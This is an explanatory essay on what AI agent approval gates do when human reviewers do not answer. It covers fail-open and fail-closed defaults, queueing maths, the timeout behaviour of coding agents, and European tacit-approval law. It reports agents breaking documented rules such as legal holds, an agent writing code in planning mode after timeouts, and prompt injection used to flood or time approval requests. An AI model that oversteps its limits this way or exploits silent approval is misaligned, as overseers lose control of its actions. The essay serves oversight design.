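# What an AI oversight system should do when the human reviewer never answers

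## The unanswered request and the choices a system has

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. Many agents stop at certain points, called approval gates, and ask a person for permission before they act. Every approval gate needs a rule for when the person never replies, and on a busy night that rule may determine the outcome of more requests than the person does.

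An approval request is unanswered if the reviewer neither approves nor refuses it before its time limit. A fail-open gate then treats the request as approved, while a fail-closed gate treats it as refused or leaves it waiting indefinitely. Engineers use the same terms for valves, where one that fails open lets fluid through when it loses power.

Governments also have to decide what happens when an authority doesn't answer an application. Under a deemed approval rule, also called positive silence or tacit approval, an application counts as granted if the authority misses its deadline. Under a deemed refusal rule, it counts as refused, usually so that the applicant can appeal. Authorities can also "stop the clock" by pausing or restarting the deadline, for example by calling an application incomplete or agreeing to an extension. People have dealt with these rules for much longer than they have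 dealt with AI agents, so the habits of officials and applicants are useful evidence of how a default affects people.

### One request at 2 a.m.

Suppose an agent is tidying a company's database overnight. At 2 a.m. it finds a table that nothing appears to use and asks the engineer on duty for permission to delete it, but she is asleep. If the agent went ahead, she couldn't count on stopping the deletion partway through. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported that the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds.

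The system can wait. The table survives, and at 8 a.m. the engineer finds one open request and an agent that has done nothing for six hours. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions in the programs that turn a model's replies into actions, an approval gate with no time limit never answers for the person, but the work stalls. Four of the five products on which Joshi had notes wait without a limit. Sending one reminder is an easy improvement. The agent also need not sit idle all night. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that saves the full state of the request, lets the agent get on with other tasks, and resumes the saved step when a yes arrives. That helps only if the other tasks don't depend on the deletion. The approval may also be out of date when it arrives, since the database at 8 a.m. may differ from the one the agent described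 at 2. *Right to History* (2026), a design for keeping verifiable records of what agents do, handles this by sending an approved action through the permission checks again.

With a ten-minute limit and a fail-closed default, the gate refuses at 2:10 and the agent skips the table. Joshi adds that if a schedule started the job and the system already knows that nobody is there, the gate should refuse at once, because waiting gains nothing. Joshi also argues that the refusal should include its source and state that the action did not happen, since a bare "denied" can lead the agent to retry or look for a way round. Written specifications tend to favour refusal. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) requires refusal, and forbids fail-open, when the system has deferred an action to gather more information and the time limit passes. For ordinary human approvals it only recommends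 refusal.

A fail-open gate lets the deletion go ahead at 2:10. If the table was unused, the work is done when the engineer wakes, but if a monthly billing job reads it, she won't find out until the end of the month. *SARC* (2026), a framework for turning legal duties into checks on a running agent, rejects this default because the gate then does nothing under load, when requests are most likely to lapse. This argument is strong for actions like deletion but weaker for those that could do little damage.

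Escalation passes the unanswered request to another reviewer, such as a second engineer or a manager. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines it as passing the decision to a person, an agent with more authority or an external workflow, with work resuming only when one of them responds. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends time limits that lead either to a second reviewer or to a safe default. The second reviewer may not answer either, so an escalation chain still needs a fail-open or fail-closed rule at its end. AWS describes the usual fallback as blocking the operation.

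An automated reviewer, a model or program that decides requests in place of a person, is available at any hour. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one for the company's coding agent, in which a classifier examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to asking the user, so at 2 a.m. the request still goes to the sleeping engineer. *SARC* argues that a check which consults a second language model inherits the unpredictability it is supposed to contain, and favors fixed rules about amounts, identities and tools.

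The last option is to do only the reversible part. The agent could back up the table or rename it, and leave the deletion for the morning. If renaming it breaks something at 3 a.m., somebody can change the name back. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) similarly sorts actions by reversibility and impact, so that low-risk ones pass without a prompt and people see the rest. Some actions, such as sending an email, have no reversible part, and even renaming the table might stop a program that needed it.

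The gate has to enforce whichever option the designer picks. Telling the model that no one answered and trusting its judgment is a poor substitute. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that they could complete only by breaking a documented rule, such as a legal hold on certain records. The approval step in the experiment did not block violations. Three open-weights models, which anyone can download, broke the rule in 47.2% of runs when the user stayed silent, 41.7% when the user questioned each step, and 68.8% when the agents worked alone. A commercial model broke the rule in 16.7% of the runs with a silent user.

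### Why requests go unanswered

Reviewers sometimes miss requests because they are asleep, but often they simply receive more than they can judge. Suppose agents send one reviewer 120 requests an hour and each takes her a minute to judge. She can answer 60, and the other 60 go unanswered however diligent she is. If the gate has no time limit, the backlog grows by 60 an hour, and after an eight-hour shift 480 requests are waiting, which is another full shift's work. Such volumes are easy to reach when agents ask about small steps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that several popular coding agents ask for approval of each command by default. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) observes that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

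A second reviewer looks like the cure, since two people can answer 120 requests an hour. But requests arrive irregularly, and nobody can save up the idle minutes of a quiet spell for the next rush. *SARC* uses a standard result from queueing theory. If requests arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each of *n* reviewers can handle μ an hour, the average wait is

W = P / (nμ − λ),

where P is the chance that a new request finds every reviewer busy. As the load nears capacity, the bottom of the fraction shrinks towards zero and the wait shoots up. For one reviewer who handles 60 an hour on average, the formula gives a wait of 1 minute at 30 requests an hour, 9 minutes at 54 and 59 minutes at 59. Two reviewers facing 120 requests have no stable average at all. With a third, the wait drops to about 27 seconds. A time limit also shortens the queue, but only by handing the overflow to the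 default.

*SARC* compares this wait with how long someone has to undo the action before the costs of doing so start to mount. If no reviewer can respond within that time, the framework requires the system to refuse the action. In its worked example, the system pauses a purchase order of €50,000 or more for up to 600 seconds and refuses it if nobody has decided by then.

Growth makes the problem worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which presents a design for a review queue for AI output in fields where errors are costly, proves that the backlog grows without bound whenever average load exceeds review capacity. If demand keeps compounding while capacity stays fixed, the backlog can stay bounded only if the share of demand admitted to the queue falls towards zero. A company that doubles its agents every few months and hires no reviewers faces this problem.

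Faster reviewing may help less than it seems. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people who check AI work and finds that average human time per task can fall while average waiting time rises, because the failures they miss come back as long pieces of rework. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and, when requests exceed it, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding people. It would also let automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions. I think these measures come before any choice of default, because each leaves fewer requests for the default to settle.

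### The bet on a single request

When a request does lapse, the system is placing a bet. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, L the loss if a harmful action runs, and D the cost of blocking a harmless one. Proceeding loses pL on average. Refusing loses (1 − p)D. Proceeding is therefore better only if

pL < (1 − p)D.

To illustrate the table with numbers, suppose a deletion has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, and blocking a harmless one costs $40 in delay. If a wrong deletion would cost $50,000, proceeding loses $250 on average and refusing loses $39.80, so the gate should refuse. If a wrong deletion would cost only $500, proceeding loses $2.50 on average, so the gate should allow it. The two choices lose the same amount on average when a wrong deletion would cost about $8,000.

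This is why the reversible option is so valuable. A backup can cut the cost of the mistake from $50,000 to $500, and so change the right answer to the same request at the same hour.

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p, though. If the chance of harm is 0.05% instead of 0.5%, even the $50,000 deletion becomes worth the risk, and few operators know the danger of a command to within a factor of ten. The rule also gives every dollar lost the same weight, but a firm that could not survive the loss should refuse at a lower p than the formula gives.

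### What a system can infer from silence

The right p for this bet is the chance of harm given that nobody replied, which may differ from the chance when the agent asked. Suppose the reviewer speaks up only to object. A share h of requests is harmful, she is watching with probability q, and when watching she objects to a share d of the harmful requests and to none of the harmless ones. A harmful request then meets silence with probability 1 − qd, and a harmless one always does. So the chance of harm given silence is

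h(1 − qd) / (1 − hqd).

With h at 2% and d at 90%, silence from a reviewer who is watching half the time lowers the chance from 2% to about 1.1%. If she is watching 5% of the time, the chance only falls to about 1.9%, so her silence is almost no evidence of consent.

Many approval gates do worse than that, because a reviewer who is present answers every request, yes or no. Silence then means that she was away, so the chance of harm stays at 2%. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a theoretical model of human oversight, includes a similar case in which the overseer chooses at random, whatever the action is worth. The model's argument for a robot that lets people switch it off assumes a somewhat rational human, and an absent reviewer gives the system no more information than a random one.

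Risky requests may be the most likely to hit the time limit, because reviewers tend to approve simple requests quickly and put difficult ones aside. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) examined pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) that coding agents submitted in late 2024 and 2025. Those touching security took a median of 3.92 hours to close, compared with 0.11 hours (under seven minutes) for the rest. Much of this gap reflects the size of the requests, but even among those with long descriptions, the medians were 16.5 and 5.7 hours. The security changes also drew more comments, so reviewers were working on them. A four-hour limit would cut off requests still under review as well as forgotten ones. If 2% of all requests are harmful, and half of the harmful ones but only a tenth of the harmless ones go unanswered, then about 9% of unanswered requests are harmful.

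An attacker can also cause the reviewer's silence deliberately. Instructions planted in a web page that the agent reads might make it send a request at 2 a.m., or bury one dangerous request under hundreds of routine ones. Flooding the reviewer gets the dangerous request approved under fail-open, but only obstructs others in the queue under fail-closed. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* caps the number of deferred actions in a session and refuses any beyond that. *Right to History* deducts a fifth of the budget reserved for a rejected request and counts a lapsed request as rejected, so flooding uses up budget.

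### When people react to the default

Reviewers and users adapt to the default, though the discussion so far has assumed that the reviewer doesn't. A reviewer whose silence halts everyone's work may start rubber-stamping, or approving requests without examining them. Users may bypass the gate by switching it off or by setting rules so broad that it no longer triggers. In response, some systems use a hard stop, which is an alert or gate that the user can't dismiss and must get cleared before continuing.

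Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains the motive. When every file write and command prompts for approval, nobody can start a large task and walk away, and some developers choose to skip the checks altogether. Lee and colleagues cite figures showing that full auto-approval rises from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among experienced ones. Either annoyance with the prompts or growing trust in the agent could produce this trend, so the figures don't isolate the effect of prompting by default.

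A little algebra shows how much bypass a fail-closed gate can bear. Let a be the share of requests that reviewers answer in time, and c the share of harmful requests they catch when they do answer. Let b be the extra share of gates that users bypass because the default is fail-closed. Under fail-open, a harmful action fails to run only if someone answers and catches it, so harmful actions run at the rate 1 − ac. Under fail-closed, everything runs at the bypassed gates, while at the others only the answered-but-missed requests get through. The rate is b + (1 − b)a(1 − c). Fail-closed lets fewer harmful actions through only if

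b < (1 − a) / (1 − a(1 − c)).

The table gives this limit for an optimistic catch rate of 80% and for a rate of 13.6%, the share of planted dangerous commands that paid testers caught in a study by Anthropic.

| Share of requests answered in time (a) | Limit on extra bypass if reviewers catch 80% | Limit if they catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 88% |
| 90% | 12% | 45% |
| 99% | 1.2% | 6.9% |

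Weak reviewers raise the limit because their gate stops few harmful actions, so bypassing it lets few more through. They also make the choice of default look minor. With 90% of requests answered and no extra bypass, careful reviewers let 18% of harmful actions run under fail-closed and 28% under fail-open. With the testers' catch rate, the figures are 78% and 88%, so better reviewing would stop far more harmful actions than a better default.

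The response rate, shown in the rows, matters as much as the columns. When reviewers answer nearly every request, the default rarely applies, and a small amount of extra bypass cancels the benefit of failing closed. When they answer only half, failing closed can help much more, but those users also have the most reason to switch the gate off.

The result depends on the assumptions that a and c are the same under both defaults and that bypassed gates stop nothing. Neither is quite right. A fail-closed default gives requesters a reason to chase the reviewer, which should raise a, but that may push her into rubber-stamping, which lowers c. A user who bypasses the gate may still have backups or an automated reviewer, in which case fail-closed can tolerate more bypassing than the table indicates.

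The comparison also leaves out the harmless work that fail-closed blocks. The following estimates include it, using the earlier figures of 0.5% of requests being harmful and $40 lost for each harmless request blocked. They assume that reviewers answer 90% of requests and catch 80% of the harmful ones they answer, with no extra bypass. If a harmful action costs $50,000, the average loss per request is about $49 under fail-closed and $70 under fail-open. If it costs $500, the losses are about $4.40 and $0.70. Fail-closed stops more harmful actions in both cases, but it has the lower average loss only when a harmful action costs $50,000.

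Outsiders can estimate some of these quantities from records. Permit, drug and patent offices work to dated deadlines, so their records bear on a, although pausing the review clock can hide a missed deadline. Coding-agent prompts and hospital alerts bear on b and c, because people approve, override or switch off these gates in large numbers. Medicare passes late drug requests to a second reviewer, which bears on how much escalation can add to a. Estimates of L and D will stay rough, because the loss from an action that never ran has to be guessed. The quantity q is the hardest to observe, because an unanswered request looks the same in the log whether the reviewer read it and had no objection or never saw it.

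## What AI agents do today when nobody answers

Coding agents stop to ask people for three kinds of input. A clarifying question asks what the user wants, such as which database a new project should use. A plan lists the steps the agent intends to take, for the user to accept or change before work begins. A permission request asks to take one action, such as running a command that deletes files. The table gives the defaults for Claude Code, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, Cognition's Devin and Google's Jules.

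| Product | Kind of request | Default when nobody answers | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Question | Waits, unless the user sets a timer | November 2026 |
| Claude Code | Permission | Waits, unless the user sets it to refuse | November 2026 |
| Cursor | Question | Waits | August 2026 |
| Codex | Question | Varies, since some questions carry a timer | July 2026 |
| Devin | Plan | Goes ahead after 30 seconds | July 2026 |
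| Jules | Plan | Goes ahead after an unstated time | July 2026 |

Claude Code and Cursor both arrived at their present rule for questions after users complained about the old one.

### The 60-second timer in Claude Code

Claude Code asks the user questions through a tool called AskUserQuestion, which used to wait for a reply. In version 2.1.198, which Anthropic released on 1 July 2026, the tool stopped waiting after 60 seconds and sent the model a message saying that the user might be away and that it should continue, using its best judgment. The fullest account, nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*, summarizes developer Olaf Alders's analysis of the program's code.

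The question showed no time limit for the first 40 seconds, then a countdown for the last 20. A user who was still thinking had no reason to hurry until the countdown appeared, and someone running several agents could easily miss it. If a user answered part of a multi-part question and stepped away, the tool submitted the partial answer and the model guessed the rest. One user wrote in *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) that the agent had answered its own questions three times in a day, the first time after "a few seconds" of thought.

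Anthropic left the change out of that version's release notes, which had thirty entries, and out of the next version's notes too. On 2 July a user, Aleksey Nogin, reported the behavior on GitHub. Within an hour another user had pointed to an undocumented setting that controlled the timer. The report drew 384 thumbs-up and 143 comments. About two days after the report, Anthropic released version 2.1.200, in which questions wait for an answer unless the user turns on a timer.

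Thariq, the developer who had made the change, apologized on the forum Hacker News. Users had told him that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs. One commenter in the discussion described leaving a job that should have run for hours and coming back to find that Claude had asked a question near the start. Colleagues who tried the timer had liked it, but Thariq accepted that it should have been optional and in the release notes. He also wrote that he had not built the tool as a safety gate, although some users had come to rely on it as one.

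The timer never applied to plan approvals or permission prompts. Users who had permission prompts on still had to approve a risky command, whatever the model had guessed. But some users skip permission prompts entirely, and others approve certain commands in advance. Suppose a user has pre-approved the deploy command, and the agent asks whether to deploy to the test servers or the live ones. That question is her last chance to stop a live deployment. If she is away for a minute and the model picks the live servers, the deployment goes ahead without a permission prompt. The headline about auto-approved actions was accurate for her, but it overstated the problem for users who had kept their permission prompts.

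The timer is still available as an option. Tsukuboshi (2026) reports in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* that users can set it to 60 seconds, five minutes, ten minutes or never. They can do this only in their personal settings, so a project's shared settings can't impose a timer on everyone who works on it. Tsukuboshi also reports that a timeout selects whichever option is highlighted, whereas the July message left the choice to the model's judgment. If that is right, an option the user had only highlighted can become the answer. On 9 November Anthropic (2026) began rejecting answers that set an undocumented time-limit field, which closed a workaround for applications that run Claude Code without its usual interface.

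### When a timer on a question makes sense

The same formula applies when the model guesses the answer to a question, with p now the chance that it guesses wrong. Suppose it guesses wrong 30% of the time, and waiting overnight loses four hours of useful work. Guessing is then better than waiting as long as a wrong guess would take less than about nine hours to fix. That would justify guessing on most questions about names, layouts or software libraries, provided the work stays in a copy that the user can throw away, but it might not justify guessing on a question about deploying to live servers.

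Even where guessing is better than waiting, 60 seconds is too short a limit. A user at the desk comparing two database designs may well need more than a minute, and a ten-minute limit would interrupt far fewer users who are still thinking. It would also keep nearly all the benefit for absent users, since ten minutes is under 2% of a nine-hour absence.

Codex has had a similar timer. The model can set a time limit on a question, and the program displaying the question may resolve it when the time runs out. Mercer (2026) wrote *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* as a guide for users who have seen Codex answer its own questions after 60 seconds. It notes that on 31 July users were still asking OpenAI for a setting to turn this off. Mercer suggests telling the model never to set a limit, and adding a small script that removes any limit it sets anyway. Without a limit, unattended work can stay paused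 forever. Mercer therefore recommends agreeing on defaults before a long run, so that the agent takes the narrowest option when it is only reading files but stops before it deletes, buys or sends anything.

OpenAI has since worked on a way for Codex to ask questions without stopping. *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.3 & alpha.4* (2026) describes test versions from September 2026 in which the model sends its questions, gets an immediate acknowledgment and keeps working until the answers arrive in a later turn. For example, an agent could ask whether documentation is for internal or public readers and rewrite the login code while it waits. A separate tool still pauses work when the next step depends on a decision. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026) adds that new questions show a countdown, which clears once the user opens the question or starts typing.

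This avoids much of the conflict between long jobs and careful answers. But it relies on the model to judge which work is independent of the question, and a late answer may still force it to redo some of that work. The details may have changed, since Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 0.169.1 on 18 November.

### Why a timeout must not look like a choice

In the first half of 2026, Cursor's agent sometimes stopped waiting for an answer and received the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have." It received the same message when a user pressed Skip. *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* (Baillie, 2026) reports eight tests over about 15 hours, in which every question came back as a skip after between 18 minutes and more than three hours. In an earlier overnight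 session the delay was 44 seconds, and at least once the false skip arrived while Baillie was filling in the answers.

When a user really skips a question, the agent learns that the user has seen it and is content to let the agent choose, so a sensible default is a reasonable response. A timeout gives the agent almost no information about what the user wants, like the absent reviewer's silence in the earlier calculation. An agent that knows a question has timed out can choose the cautious option, turn to other work or ask again. But if it receives a false skip after asking which files to delete, it has reason to think that the user trusts its choice. The log will also wrongly show that the user declined to answer, which will mislead anyone who investigates the deletion later.

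Cursor's staff gave conflicting explanations. In *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, one staff member described the behavior as a default meant to suit most users, but staff told Baillie it was a bug. When an idle connection dropped, the program closed the pending question with an empty result and reported it to the model as a skip. The bug better explains the erratic delays, since a deliberate timer would normally fire after a set interval.

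In June, Cursor staff told the user who had opened *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* that they had removed the automatic skip, but the agent's question was still skipped in all three of that user's tests on the latest version. Users had also tried giving the agent a written rule to wait, but staff explained in *Problem with cursor skipping the questions* that this could not work reliably because the program itself could lose track of the question. Since version 3.10, the question stays open even if the connection drops. Cursor never added a separate message for timeouts, because its staff believed they had removed the only way a skip could occur without the user.

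Waiting can also confuse people. In August a Cursor user reported an apparent crash under the title *Freezes on “Asking Questions” During Long Runs*, and staff replied that the agent pauses there for an answer. A user who mistakes a waiting agent for a broken one may restart it and lose the question, so a product needs to make it obvious when it is waiting. Anthropic's developer toolkit can send a message by Slack, email or phone when Claude is waiting for approval.

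The Claude Code message of July was better than Cursor's on this point because it reported that nobody had replied, although it then told the model to go ahead anyway. When a user answers only some of the questions, the model should be able to tell which answers came from the user and which are missing. Accurate reporting still doesn't guarantee cautious behavior, as the experiment by Lee and colleagues showed, so the gate has to block the action.

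### Plans that approve themselves

Devin waits thirty seconds for comments on its plan and then starts work, according to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*. Users can change this default, and for a complex task they can click "Wait for my approval". An ordinary reader reads perhaps 120 words in that time, and Devin's plans often include code to inspect. The default gives a user who is already watching a chance to object, but hardly enough time to review the plan.

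Google's coding agent Jules goes ahead with its plan if the user navigates away. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* mentions a timer but not its length, and tells users they needn't "babysit". Since 26 January 2026 a second agent, the Planning Critic, has reviewed and refined plans that no person has to approve. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates but doesn't give the starting rate. If the reduction is relative, a failure rate of 20% would fall to about 18%.

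This helps, but a plan can work as designed and still be the wrong plan. The critic might detect that a step would break the program's tests, but it can't account for the user's intention to scrap that part of the program next week unless somebody has written this down where it can look. An automated reviewer therefore makes a timer on plans safer but doesn't replace the user's input.

Approving the plan automatically when a timer runs out is fairly easy to defend here, because Jules hasn't written any code yet and will work on a copy of the project in a virtual machine. If the plan is bad, the user can discard the result, losing some computing time and the time it took to notice the problem. This defense fails if the plan includes steps that affect anything outside the copy, such as changing a live database, because one missed deadline would approve them all. The agent should ask for separate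 permission for each of those steps when it gets to them.

An unanswered question also shouldn't count as approval of a plan. Cursor has a planning mode in which the agent should propose changes without making them. In February 2026, a user reported in *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code* that the agent started writing code in this mode after its questions timed out. Cursor staff called this a known issue and could only suggest answering before the time ran out.

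### Permission for a single action

Automatic approval after a timeout is hardest to justify for permission requests. The prompt appears because a rule or a person has already decided that the action needs approval. If the system then approves the action when the user doesn't answer, the prompt has only delayed it. A timer would do little harm for actions that are easy to undo, but the product could allow those without asking and spare the user a prompt.

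The simplest alternative is to wait. Anthropic lets developers who build on Claude Code leave permission requests and questions pending indefinitely. If the answer may take longer than the program can reasonably keep running, the program can save the session, shut down and resume later. Waiting is of little use for a scheduled job, though. On 6 November, Anthropic added a setting that refuses any action that would otherwise wait for permission and lets the agent continue with the rest of its turn.

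A sample program for Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, refuses an action if the user never gives a clear answer. Before the agent makes a simulated purchase of ten shares, the user gets five chances to approve or reject it, each lasting five seconds. A yes or no takes effect at once. Silence or an unclear reply uses up a chance, and after the fifth the program refuses the purchase. The limits are short because the sample is a demonstration. With the same limits, a real user who looked away for 25 seconds would lose the trade.

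The sample also tries to prevent an agent from repeating its request until a tired user gives in. Once the program has refused one request, it refuses all further requests arising from the same instruction, and it also caps the number of rounds. A timeout counts as a refusal, so a user who returns a minute later can't approve anything without giving a new instruction, even though she never said no. This is the reverse of Cursor's mistake, and a program could avoid it by treating a refusal as final only when the user actually said no.

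An agent whose actions are repeatedly blocked may achieve nothing, or may finish most of a job but leave out an important part. When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's auto mode, runs without a user interface ended after repeated blocks because there was nobody to ask. Ending the run gives up whatever the agent could still have done, but it leaves an obvious failure for someone to find, which may be better than a job that looks complete but isn't.

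Some requests go unanswered because of the software that delivers or checks them. Until 31 October, Claude Code's cloud sessions could cancel a form from an outside tool without showing it to the user. Developers can also attach their own checks to Claude Code, and if a check crashed, the action would run anyway. On 3 November, Anthropic added an option to block the action instead. If that option is off and a check crashes, an action may still run even though the operator has chosen to refuse requests that nobody answers.

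## European laws that treat silence as consent

Deemed approval can give an applicant a permit that no official decided to grant. Suppose a café owner asks the town for permission to put tables on the pavement, and the town has eight weeks to decide. The eight weeks start only when her application is complete. If she left out a drawing, the town can ask for it, and in many systems the deadline then pauses or starts again. If the town doesn't decide in time, she has her permit. It normally has the same legal force as a signed one, and it gives her exactly what she asked for. The town has lost its chance to add conditions, such as requiring her to clear the tables by ten o'clock.

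An applicant who gets a permit for outdoor tables because the town didn't answer in time still has to prove that the permit exists. A police officer will want to see a document, and she has only a copy of her application and the date the deadline passed. Many laws let her ask for a certificate, but the office that didn't answer her application has to issue it. The town can also annul the permit if it was unlawful, and neighbors can challenge it, though they may not hear of it until the tables appear.

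Unlike deemed consent, deemed refusal exists so that the applicant can appeal. A court can't hear an appeal against a decision that nobody made, so the law treats the silence as a refusal. English planning law, for example, lets applicants appeal when a council misses its deadline. A fail-closed approval gate also refuses when nobody answers, but the agent usually can't appeal. Deemed refusal is therefore closer to escalation than to the gate's automatic refusal.

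*The Sound of Silence in European Administrative Law* (Dragos, Kovač and Tolsma) compares thirteen countries and the EU's own institutions, and finds that no legal system always treats silence as approval or always treats it as refusal. The law can also treat silence as no decision at all. *Silence of the EU authorities* (Athanasiadou and Eliantonio, 2020) explains that the EU Treaties let people sue an institution for failing to act but don't turn its inaction into a yes or a no. Particular EU laws can do so. In merger control, for instance, when the European Commission misses a deadline, the law implies a decision in the companies' favor.

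### Spain and Italy

Under Article 24 of Spain's Law 39/2015, the general statute on administrative procedure, an applicant who receives no decision by the deadline may treat the application as granted unless a statute, EU law or international law provides otherwise. The deadline is three months if no other rule sets one.

Exceptions narrow this rule considerably. Silence counts as refusal if approval would give the applicant rights over public property or a public service, if the activity could harm the environment, or if the applicant is claiming compensation from the state. The café owner would therefore be refused in Spain, because the pavement is public property. Other statutes add further exceptions. A Dutch parliamentary paper from 2008–09, published in the Officiële bekendmakingen, the Netherlands' official record, called Spain the best-known example of silent approval but noted that,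 under an earlier law with a similar general rule, most central government permit schemes were exempt.

If silence counts as approval, the authority can afterwards only confirm it. The authority can still decide either way after a silent refusal. It must issue a certificate of silence within 15 days of the deadline, and the applicant may also use any other proof.

Spanish law also grants an applicant's appeal against a silent refusal if the higher authority doesn't answer in time either, except in the fields listed in Article 24, such as public property and the environment. This is an escalation chain that approves a request by default when the last reviewer doesn't answer, unless a mistake could be hard to undo.

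Italy's Law 241/1990 has a similar general rule, called *silenzio assenso*. Under Article 20, an application counts as accepted if the authority doesn't answer by the deadline, which is 30 days unless another rule sets a longer one. The authority may suspend the deadline once, for up to 30 days, to obtain missing information. The exceptions include heritage, the environment, defense, public security, immigration and health. A refusal that arrives after the deadline has no effect, so an authority that later objects must use the stricter procedure for annulling a permit.

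Since 2021, applicants in Italy have been able to ask the authority for proof of approval by silence. This is an electronic statement that the deadline has passed and the application has succeeded. If the authority doesn't supply it within ten days, applicants can write the statement themselves, and are liable if it is false.

Spain and Italy have both found it hard to decide whether silence can approve something unlawful. The Spanish Supreme Court has held since 2009 that nobody can acquire by silence a right to build that contradicts the planning rules. This protects the town plan, but an applicant who never got an answer can't be quite sure she has a permit. Some Italian judges took a similar view until the Council of State, the highest administrative court, ruled in 2022 that the permit exists even if the application fell short of the legal requirements. The authority can then remove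 the permit only by annulling it within a limited time. I think the Italian rule is better for anyone who has to borrow money or hire builders, but it leaves more unlawful permits in force when nobody checks.

### What happened in the Netherlands

The EU Services Directive of 2006 spread deemed approval to countries that had used it less. Article 13(4) treats a service provider's application as granted if the authority misses its deadline. Governments may choose another arrangement if an overriding public interest justifies it, which can include the interests of third parties. The period starts only when the application is complete, and the authority may extend it once.

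The Dutch added their version, the *lex silencio positivo*, to their general administrative law in 2009. Schueler, Blekemolen and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluatie van een drietal versnellingsinstrumenten uit de Awb*, evaluated it for the government along with two other remedies for late decisions, penalty payments and a fast route to court. They surveyed 465 public bodies, of which 253 replied, and held 16 interviews. They found that very few permits for services were granted by silence. Environmental permits, the kind needed for building work, were granted this way somewhat more often because so many people apply for them.

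The rule still had a fairly strong effect on officials before the deadline. According to Schueler and colleagues, this was mainly because officials didn't want to be responsible for the damage an unexamined permit might do to neighbors or the public. Deemed approval therefore worked mostly as a threat, which depended on officials being at their desks and caring about the result, so it would not make a sleeping engineer respond. The evidence is also somewhat weak because it consists largely of what officials and applicants reported. Officials mostly credited faster decisions to a broader effort to improve service.

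Authorities also misused their power to suspend deadlines, and time pressure sometimes made their decisions worse. The evaluation reports these side effects for the three remedies together, so they can't all be attributed to silent approval, but they are still a reason to distrust figures for decisions made "on time".

The rule helped applicants less than its name suggests. A silent permit was considerably less certain than an explicit one, and its holder could no longer use the penalty payment or go to court to force a proper decision. A silent environmental permit took effect only after the period for objections had ended or, if a neighbor objected, after the authority had dealt with the objection, so a builder who started work the morning after the authority's deadline had no permit in force.

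The Netherlands then dropped the rule for these permits. The Omgevingswet, a single statute for planning and the environment, took effect on 1 January 2024. A late decision under it no longer produces a permit, as the law firm VBK explained in *De Lex silencio positivo vervalt in de nieuwe Omgevingswet* (2021). An applicant can still send the authority a formal notice and claim a penalty payment if the decision remains late.

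An advisory group on housing has since recommended bringing back silent approval for home building. In *Vragen van het lid Welzijn* (Welzijn and Keijzer, 2025), a written exchange in parliament, housing minister Mona Keijzer explained why the government refused. EU law and the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental rights, require a proper assessment or an extended procedure before approval of projects with considerable environmental effects. They don't rule out silent approval of a purely technical building permit. But the only new homes that still need that permit are those without their own plot, such as apartments, and the government thought it too risky to let these be built without a check against the technical building rules.

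The Dutch had already removed the simpler houses from the permit system, so the remaining buildings were riskier on average. When an operator stops an approval gate from asking about harmless commands, the remaining prompts are riskier on average too, and they should have a stricter default than the original mix.

The minister also doubted that delays were much of a problem. More than 95% of the technical building applications at issue got a decision in time. Before the Omgevingswet, environmental permits in the regular procedure took 49.5 days on average, against a limit of 56, and just over 90% of applications led to a permit. The informal talks before an application took longer, at 82 days. These figures don't show whether silent approval made decisions faster, because the 49.5-day average comes from the years when the rule applied and there is no matching figure for the years since.

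Parliament's lower house had also voted for escalation, under which an application for a building permit would pass to the minister if the municipality missed its deadline. Keijzer wanted to remove this from the bill, citing a study done with local governments. The minister would still need the municipality's knowledge of, for instance, the local soil, and its consent on related permits. Municipalities warned that they might reject incomplete applications more often, or act strategically to keep the case. A municipality might also grant a permit a day or two after losing the power to do so, since nothing would clearly signal that the power had moved. The minister had a motive to object, because the extra work would have fallen to her ministry. Still, the problem of late approvals could easily arise in software, if the first reviewer presses "approve" after the request has gone to someone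 else.

### Poland's new time limits

Poland, by contrast, is expanding silent approval. Its Code of Administrative Procedure already allowed silent approval, but only where a specific statute provided for it, and few did. An Act of 11 June 2026, *Ustawa o zmianie niektórych ustaw w celu uproszczenia procedur administracyjnych* (Dziennik Ustaw, 2026), adds a varied list of cases. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm REVERA's *Poland Expands the Tacit Approval Mechanism*.

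| What silence will approve | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Use of a rescue vehicle with emergency priority on the road | 60 days |
| Extension of a permit to collect or process waste | 60 days |
| Entry of a historic vehicle in the register of monuments | 90 days |
| Start of business as a small payment institution | 4 months |
| Cancellation of tax debts up to one month's minimum wage | 60 days |
| A local committee's opinion on a license to sell alcohol | 30 days |

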